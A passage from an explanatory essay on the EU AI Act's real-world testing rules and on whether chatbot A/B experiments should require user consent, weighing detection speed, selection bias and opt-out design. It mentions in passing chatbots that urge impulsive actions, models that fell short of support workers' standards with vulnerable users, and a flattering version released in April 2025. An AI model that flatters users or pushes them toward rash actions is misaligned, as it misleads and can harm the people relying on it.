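6. It ends the test within six months, or within a year if it notifies the authority and explains why it needs longer.

The company must also report serious incidents and either fix their cause at once or suspend the test. It is liable for damage under the ordinary rules. The authority can stop the test or inspect it without warning. The police may skip consent if asking for it would make a test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards.

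Consent and reversal are weaker protections than they look. Applicants who need a job may worry that refusing will count against them, even if the form says it won't, so their consent may not be entirely free. Reversing a ranking helps only if someone does it in time. If the system drops a good candidate and the company hires somebody else, correcting the list a month later doesn't give the candidate the job. Reversal is even harder with a chatbot, because the company can withdraw a reply but can't take back a message that a user has already sent to a spouse on its advice.

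### Which systems the EU rules cover

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, widening the scope of real-world testing and postponing many other rules for high-risk systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July. Article 60 has applied since 2 August, as Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* records.

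| System | Rules for real-world testing | When the main high-risk requirements apply |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education | Articles 60 and 61 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices and toys | Articles 60 and 61, since the amendments | 2 August 2028 |
| Products in Annex I, Section B, such as cars, aircraft and now machinery | New Article 60a, if a member state chooses to allow such tests | Through the laws for each product |
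| A general chatbot with no high-risk purpose | None of these articles | Not applicable |

Article 60a still requires consent, the right to withdraw and protection for vulnerable people, but it leaves out the condition about reversing or disregarding the system's decisions. The omission makes some sense for a car, since nobody can undo an emergency stop, but it removes a safeguard where mistakes can be most dangerous.

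The testing rules therefore apply well before most of the requirements the tests are meant to check. Until those requirements apply, a company could release the system without meeting them, so it may see little reason to seek approval for a test.

Most experiments on chatbots fall outside Articles 60 and 61. The articles concern tests of high-risk systems before they go on the market. A general assistant is not normally a high-risk system, and companies usually run A/B tests on products that people already use. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may still apply.

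### Should ordinary product experiments need consent?

The Act justifies asking for consent by the possible consequences of testing for individuals (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 141*). The same reasoning supports requiring consent when testing a chatbot that urges impulsive actions, because it can have serious consequences for its users whether or not the law classes it as high-risk.

Developers also can't assume that their experiments exclude vulnerable people. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites a survey of 2,028 people in the UK in which 33% said they used AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. People often reveal distress gradually, in conversations that begin with work or study, so a company can't screen them out at the start. All six models tested in the paper fell short of support workers' standards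 in some conversations. If one conversation in 300 involves a severely vulnerable person, as Sharma and colleagues found, an A/B test with 100,000 conversations will include more than 300 such conversations.

One objection is that asking for consent would slow the detection of harm. Suppose a new meal planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 conversations. By the rule of three, the company needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such mistake. If 10,000 users each hold ten conversations a week, that takes three weeks. If the company has to ask them first and only one in ten agrees, it takes 30 weeks.

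A large service can avoid this delay by inviting 100,000 users instead of 10,000, which brings the time back to three weeks. A small company may not have enough users to do this. Selection bias is harder to fix. People who agree to try an experimental chatbot may be more confident or less distressed than those who decline, so harm to the second group may appear only after the full release.

A consent rule that covered only limited tests would protect people badly, because it would give companies a reason to skip them. If a company needed consent to give a new version to 1% of its users but not to give it to everyone, the easiest course would be to release it to everyone at once. All its users would then be part of an experiment with no control group and no early warning of problems.

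Whether researchers need consent should probably depend on how much risk the experiment adds. If they deliberately make a chatbot more flattering or emotionally engaging to study the effects on people, they should ask first, and academic trials have shown that enough people will agree. A company should also ask before testing a new version it already suspects is harmful. For a routine comparison of two versions that have both passed safety tests, clear notice and an easy way to opt out seem enough. Privacy-protected monitoring for danger should cover all users, and companies should be able to withdraw a harmful version without waiting for users' consent.

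Notices are easy to ignore, so the opt-out would have to be visible in the chat itself, perhaps as a button that brings back the old version. Even then, many users in April 2025 might not have used such a button, because they liked being flattered.
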